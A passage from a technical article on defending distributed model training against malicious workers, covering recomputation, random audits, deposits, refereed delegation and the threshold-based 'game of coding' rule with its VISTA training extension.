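Smaller stages are much riskier. If the same 256 workers form 16 stages of 16, the lemma's guarantee holds for at most five attackers. The experiments mainly use 16 stages of eight, for which the limit is negative, so there is no guarantee even with a single attacker.

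The experiments avoided this problem by fixing the number of attackers in each stage. In one test, three of the eight workers in every stage were malicious and used a mixture of attacks. The verifiers caught 92% of them, and the final loss was 3.83, compared with 3.82 without attacks. Another test had 16 stages, each with six attackers among its 16 workers. If the operator had assigned those 96 attackers at random, at least one stage would almost certainly have lacked an honest majority. A bad assignment lasts until the operator moves the workers or removes the attackers, whereas a bad sample lasts for one round.

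## Recomputing work and rewarding accepted answers

In the impossibility proof, attackers can send anything without penalty. A server can change this by having someone repeat a worker's calculation, or by paying workers only for answers it accepts.

Repeating a worker's calculation requires the data it used. In open training runs for language models the text is public, so anyone can check whether a worker computed the right gradient on its assigned examples. In ordinary federated learning the data stay with the worker, so others can't repeat the calculation. Even if they could, checking the arithmetic wouldn't expose attackers who compute correctly on invented data, as the attackers in the proof do.

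With shared data, each task has a right answer that the server could find by doing the task itself. But a server that did every task wouldn't need workers, so the aim is to recompute as little as possible.

### Several workers on the same task

The server can give each task to several workers and accept the most common answer. DRACO, a 2018 training system, uses this kind of redundancy for gradients and needs $2f+1$ copies of each gradient to tolerate $f$ attackers. If honest copies agree exactly, a minority of attackers has no effect, whereas it can still shift a median.

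The vote on each task works only if most of the workers who compute that task are honest. If the server assigns workers at random and 30% of them are malicious, attackers outvote the honest workers on 21.6% of tasks with three copies and on 9.9% with nine. If 70% are malicious, the honest workers win 21.6% of tasks with three copies and 9.9% with nine, so extra copies make things worse.

Error-correcting codes require less computation than plain repetition but even more honest workers. *Game of Coding*, a tutorial by Akbari Nodehi, Cadambe and Maddah-Ali (2026), describes a code that combines $K$ tasks, each a polynomial of degree $d$, so that every worker does only one coded task. The honest workers must then outnumber the attackers by more than $(K-1)d$. For five tasks of degree 2 and ten attackers, the code requires 19 honest workers and 29 calculations in total. Plain repetition requires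 only 11 honest workers, but each of the 21 workers does all five tasks, for a total of 105 calculations.

A server that can recompute a task itself needs far fewer honest workers, because a single honest result is enough to reveal that something is wrong. If 70% of workers are attackers, sending a task to 13 workers gives a just over 99% chance that at least one is honest. Over 1,000 tasks, the server has to send each task to 33 workers to keep the risk that any task goes only to attackers below 1%. Attackers can still force the server to recompute by disagreeing on purpose, so it has to exclude every worker it catches returning a wrong result.

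### Random checks

It is cheaper to check only some of the work. Suppose the server recomputes each update with probability $c$ and permanently excludes any worker that sent a false one. An attacker that sends $k$ false updates goes unnoticed with probability

$$(1-c)^k .$$

With $c = 5\%$, an attacker has a 95% chance of escaping detection after one false update but only a 0.6% chance after a hundred. On average, the server catches a persistent attacker on its 20th false update.

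This method doesn't require any worker to be honest, and the share of attackers doesn't affect the chance of catching each one, but a larger share does more damage. At this rate, 700 attackers would get about 13,300 false updates past the server before it had excluded them all, and they could return under new names if identities are easy to create. A single undetected update can also ruin a model, unless the server limits the size of updates or can return to an earlier version.

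The server can also require a deposit. If a false update earns the attacker $G$ and detection costs it a deposit $D$, cheating loses money on average when

$$cD > (1-c)\,G .$$

If the server checks 5% of the work, the deposit has to be more than 19 times the gain from cheating. But the server may not know that gain, especially if the attacker profits outside the system, for instance from a backdoor in a competitor's model.

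Other workers can do the checking if the server lacks the computing power. *Secure Distributed Training at Scale* (2021), which describes the system that puts newcomers on probation, has randomly chosen participants recompute the gradients of others. A shared random seed determines which examples each participant uses, so the others can reproduce its work. The system has no trusted server to settle accusations, and its guarantees assume that attackers are a minority.

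A trusted server can recompute any disputed update, so a malicious checker can't get an honest worker excluded. But the checker can still approve a false update. If 70% of workers are malicious and one random worker checks each update, only 30% of the checks are reliable. With ten random checkers per update, at least one is honest 97% of the time.

### Settling a dispute by recomputing one step

The server may be unable to repeat even one whole task, such as a long stretch of training. *Refereed delegation* divides the task into small steps, so the server has to repeat only one. Akbari Nodehi and colleagues describe a version from blockchain systems called optimistic verification, in which a result counts as correct unless somebody challenges it.

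The method uses a *hash*, a short fingerprint of data. It is practically impossible to find two different inputs with the same hash. Suppose a task consists of four training steps on the loss $x^2/2$ with step size 0.1, starting at $x = 2$. Each step multiplies $x$ by 0.9, so the correct values are 1.8, 1.62, 1.458 and 1.3122. A malicious worker does the first two steps correctly, claims 1.7 for the third, and multiplies that by 0.9 to get 1.53 for the fourth.

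1. The worker hashes its four values, then hashes the first two hashes together and the last two together, and finally combines these into a single hash. It sends the server this hash and its final answer.
2. A challenger repeats the task and gets a different final hash.
3. Both reveal the two hashes from which they made the final one. Those for steps 1 and 2 match, so the first disagreement is in step 3 or 4.
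4. Both reveal their values for these steps. They differ at step 3, where the worker has 1.7 and the challenger has 1.458.
5. The server takes the value on which both agree, 1.62, computes $0.9 \times 1.62 = 1.458$, and rejects the worker's result.

Each exchange halves the part in dispute, so a dispute over a 1,000-step task takes about ten exchanges, and one over a million-step task takes about twenty. The server still runs only one step itself. A false accusation fails in the same way, however many attackers support it.

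One honest challenger is therefore enough, but it must repeat every task that attackers might falsify, and its objection must reach the server in time. On blockchains, where messages can be delayed or censored, the period for objections often lasts several days. A trusted server that communicates directly with the challengers could use a shorter period, but it must still allow time to repeat the task or be ready to undo any training that used a false result.

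The method also requires honest workers to get exactly the same numbers. Different processors can round differently, and even a tiny difference changes the hash, so two honest workers could have a dispute. A server that recomputes whole updates can accept small differences, but attackers can then make changes within that tolerance.

| Method for shared data | Extra computation | What has to be honest |
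|---|---|---|
| Majority among copies | Every additional copy | More than half of each task's copies |
| Copies, with the server settling disagreements | Every additional copy, plus each disputed task | One copy of each task |
| Random checks by the server | A share $c$ of all tasks | No worker, but unchecked false updates get through |
| Refereed delegation | A full repeat by each challenger and one step by the server | One challenger that checks every task |
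| Cryptographic proof of the calculation | Often more than the task itself | No worker |

The last row is *verifiable computing*, in which the worker attaches a proof that the server can check quickly. According to Akbari Nodehi and colleagues, one machine can typically produce proofs only for calculations of up to about 100 million elementary operations, far fewer than modern models need. Most of these systems also rely on exact arithmetic, so proving rounding and other approximations takes a lot of computation.

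Cryptographic protocols for a dishonest majority let several parties compute a joint result, such as the sum of their updates. Even if all but one of the parties are malicious, the inputs stay secret and nobody can change the calculation without being detected. But the protocols accept whatever each party enters, so an update based on invented data is added to the sum like any other.

### Paying only for answers that agree

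The *game of coding* is meant for calculations whose honest results differ slightly. The original paper, *Game of Coding* (Akbari Nodehi, Cadambe and Maddah-Ali, 2024), considers one honest worker and one attacker who are both asked for the same unknown number $u$. The honest report has a random error of at most $\Delta$. The attacker knows $u$ and can report anything, but doesn't know the honest worker's error.

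The server announces a threshold $\eta \ge 2$. It accepts the two reports if they differ by at most $\eta\Delta$, uses their midpoint as its answer, and pays both workers. Otherwise it rejects both reports and pays neither worker. The threshold can't be below 2 because two honest reports can differ by as much as $2\Delta$.

This rule limits the error whatever the attacker wants. The midpoint is at most $\eta\Delta/2$ from the honest report, which is at most $\Delta$ from the truth, so an accepted answer is wrong by at most

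$$\left(\frac{\eta}{2}+1\right)\Delta .$$

The impossibility argument doesn't rule this out, because the server may refuse to answer. But an attacker can force it to refuse every time by sending a number far from the truth. The game therefore assumes that the attacker wants its report accepted, either for the payment or because a rejected report can't influence the result.

Let $P$ be the probability of acceptance and $E$ the mean squared error of accepted answers. The attacker's utility rises with both, while the server's rises with $P$ but falls with $E$. The server chooses its threshold first, and the attacker then chooses the response that maximizes its own utility.

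### How the threshold affects error and acceptance

Let $\Delta$ be 1, and suppose every honest error $x$ between −1 and 1 is equally likely. The attacker reports $u+z$. If $z$ lies between $\eta-1$ and $\eta+1$, the server accepts when $x \ge z-\eta$, which has probability

$$P = \frac{\eta+1-z}{2}.$$

A larger $z$ makes acceptance less likely but increases the error. The midpoint is off by $(x+z)/2$. Among accepted reports, $x$ is spread evenly between $1-2P$ and 1. Substituting $z = \eta+1-2P$ shows that $x+z$ is spread evenly between $\eta+2-4P$ and $\eta+2-2P$, so

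$$E = \frac14\left[(\eta+2-3P)^2 + \frac{P^2}{3}\right].$$

Akbari Nodehi and colleagues prove that no other attack gives a larger error at the same acceptance probability, provided that $\eta$ is at least 8/3. Below that, the attacker can sometimes do slightly better by mixing two values of $z$. (The result also assumes that the possible range of $u$ is very large compared with $\Delta$.)

In their first example, the utilities are

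$$U_{\text{attacker}} = \ln E + \tfrac34 \ln P, \qquad U_{\text{server}} = -E + 25P .$$

The attacker would trade a 1% lower chance of acceptance for an increase of more than 0.75% in the squared error. Maximising its utility gives an acceptance probability of $P \approx 0.092\,(\eta+2)$ and a squared error of $E \approx 0.132\,(\eta+2)^2$, until $P$ reaches 1 at a threshold $\eta$ of about 8.8. A looser threshold therefore leads to more acceptances but also larger errors.

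| Threshold $\eta$ | Acceptance $P$ | Squared error $E$ | Server's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37% | 2.10 | 7.1 |
| 4 | 55% | 4.73 | 9.1 |
| 6.75 | 81% | 10.07 | 10.1 |
| 8 | 92% | 13.15 | 9.9 |
| 10 | 100% | 20.33 | 4.7 |

The best threshold for the server is about 6.75. The attacker then reports a number 6.14 above or below the truth, and the server accepts 81% of the time. This is much better than never getting an answer, but the typical error is 3.2, compared with 0.58 for the honest worker's report alone. The server tolerates the larger error because it can't tell which worker is honest, and because getting an answer counts for a lot in this utility function.

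In the second published example, every threshold up to about 25 gives the server the same utility. That utility is $P/\sqrt E$, and the attacker gives $\ln P$ a weight of 1/4. Both $P$ and $\sqrt E$ then rise in proportion to $\eta+2$, so their ratio stays constant. The published optimum of 3.75 is therefore no better than 2 or 8.

### When the attacker has other aims

Suppose the server expects the attacker from the first example and sets the threshold to 6.75, but it faces the attacker from the second, who cares less about acceptance. The acceptance rate falls from 81% to 33%, the squared error rises from 10.1 to 15.1, and the server's utility falls from 10.1 to −7.0. The best threshold against this attacker would have been 2, at which the server would have accepted only 15% of the time.

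In the third example, the attacker's utility is $\ln E + \frac14\ln(P+0.3)$. Because of the added 0.3, this utility no longer falls to minus infinity when the acceptance rate is zero. The server's utility is $-E+P$, so it chooses the strictest threshold, 2, and the attacker's best response is always rejected. Akbari Nodehi and colleagues present this as a case where the two sides' interests conflict too much for them to cooperate.

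An attacker who only wants to stop training may not have this utility function. A competitor, for example, might give up the payment to delay a rival's model. Because the rule requires *all* reports to agree, it is particularly vulnerable to such an attacker when there are many workers. One saboteur among 1,000 honest workers can block every round, but could hardly move a median. The server can respond to a rejection by recomputing the task and excluding whoever was wrong, but only if the data are shared rather than private.

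The game also assumes that the attacker can't see the honest report before sending its own. An attacker that saw it could place its number exactly 6.75 away, in the same direction as the honest report's error. The server would then always accept, with a squared error of 15.1. The standard threat model for aggregation rules allows attackers to see honest updates first, so the game assumes a weaker attacker in this respect.

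Knowing the true value $u$ gives attackers no further advantage. In *Game of Coding under Computation-Dependent Adversarial Noise*, Akbari Nodehi and Maddah-Ali (2026) consider attackers who choose a different distribution of errors for each value of $u$. Acceptance and accuracy depend only on the errors in the reports, so the attackers would get the same results by using the average of these distributions every time. The proof also covers vectors and any number of workers, as long as at least one is honest.

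### More identities

With more than two workers, the server accepts if the highest and lowest reports differ by at most $\eta\Delta$, and it uses their midpoint. The number of false identities then hardly matters, because only the two extreme reports affect the result. If the attacker submits both extremes, the honest reports lie between them, which keeps the midpoint closer to the truth. The attacker does best by controlling just one extreme, which takes only one identity.

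A second 2024 paper, *Game of Coding*, studies Sybil-resistant learning and develops this version for many workers. Akbari Nodehi and colleagues explain in their tutorial that, at the best threshold, additional identities don't change the acceptance rate, the error or the attacker's utility. But that utility depends only on $P$ and $E$ and leaves out payments. If the server pays every accepted identity, an attacker with nine identities collects nine payments, so it still has a reason to create them.

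Every group must also include at least one honest worker. If the server picks two workers at random from a pool that is 70% malicious, both are malicious 49% of the time. They can then agree on any number, and the server will accept it. A group of 13 almost always includes an honest worker, but then 13 workers must do the same calculation.

More honest workers usually help. With ten honest workers and one attacker in the first example, and the threshold still at 6.75, the attacker's best strategy is to ensure acceptance, and the squared error falls from 10.1 to 6.1. However, the tutorial also reports a case in which adding honest workers lowered the server's utility because the attacker changed its strategy in response.

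### Learning what an unknown attacker wants

The server can try to learn the attacker's priorities by testing different thresholds. It can't measure the error directly because it never learns the true value. But if the attacker responds optimally, $P$ and $E$ always lie on the curve derived above, so the server can calculate the error from how often it accepts at a given threshold.

A method from 2025 first tests a fixed list of thresholds equally often and then keeps the one that seems best. Akbari Nodehi, Moradi and Maddah-Ali (2026) point out in *Learning from Acceptance* that bad thresholds also do harm while the server is testing them. Their method concentrates on promising thresholds as it learns. They prove that its average loss per round, compared with always using the best threshold, shrinks to zero over time.

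In a simulation of 100,000 rounds, the older method spent 45,920 rounds testing 14 thresholds, while the new one tried only 11 over the whole run. On a scale where the best and worst thresholds are 1 apart, the older method lost an average of 0.14 per round and the new one 0.09.

Both methods assume an attacker who considers only the current round. One who plans ahead could deliberately get rejected at strict thresholds so that the server learns to use a looser one. The tutorial lists defending against such an attacker as an open problem. A saboteur who doesn't care about payment also doesn't stay on the curve, so the server would calculate the wrong error from the acceptance rate.

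### Training a model with this rule

*VISTA* (Akbari Nodehi, Mohajer and colleagues, 2026) applies the game to a whole training run. In each round, the server announces a threshold, and all workers report the gradient of the same loss. If every pair of reports is close enough, the server takes a step with the combined gradient. Otherwise it leaves the model unchanged.

The best threshold changes during training. Early on, the true gradient is long, so the server can tolerate large errors to take steps more often. Near the end, the same errors would be larger than the gradient. VISTA therefore keeps the expected squared error at a fixed multiple of the gradient's squared length, which it estimates from earlier accepted rounds. Once the threshold has fallen to 2, its strictest value, the server shortens its steps instead.

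For smooth losses, they prove that the smallest expected squared gradient over $T$ rounds falls at least as fast as $\ln T/\sqrt T$, up to a constant factor, which is about the same rate as ordinary training. The proof assumes that the server knows the attacker's priorities and the exact length of the gradient. It also assumes that accepted gradients are correct on average, so the attacker's errors cancel over time.

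They justify this last assumption by arguing that a short-sighted attacker chooses errors symmetrically, above the truth as often as below. But the original paper's analysis shows that an attacker who always errs on the same side gets the same acceptance rate and squared error when the server uses the midpoint. So even a short-sighted attacker loses nothing by pushing in the same direction every time, and the errors then add up.

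Suppose the attacker from the first example does this at the strictest threshold, with the loss $x^2/2$. The accepted gradients are then too high by $1.45\Delta$ on average, and the model settles around $-1.45\Delta$ instead of 0, however long training continues. Akbari Nodehi and colleagues treat persistent bias as the strategy of an attacker who plans over several rounds, and leave it to future work.

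VISTA was tested on two real models, with one honest worker and one attacker. One was a small network with 23,942 parameters for handwritten digits, and the other was ResNet-18, an image network with 11.2 million parameters, trained on CIFAR-10. For both, loose fixed thresholds reduced the training loss quickly at first, while strict ones did better later. VISTA did better overall than the fixed thresholds.

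The VISTA paper describes its work as the first to address decentralised learning where attackers dominate, although in 2019 Zeno had already used clean data to train models despite a malicious majority. VISTA's experiments used a simulated attacker whose priorities the server knew. The results therefore show that adjusting the threshold works against the assumed attacker, but they provide no evidence that real attackers would behave this way.
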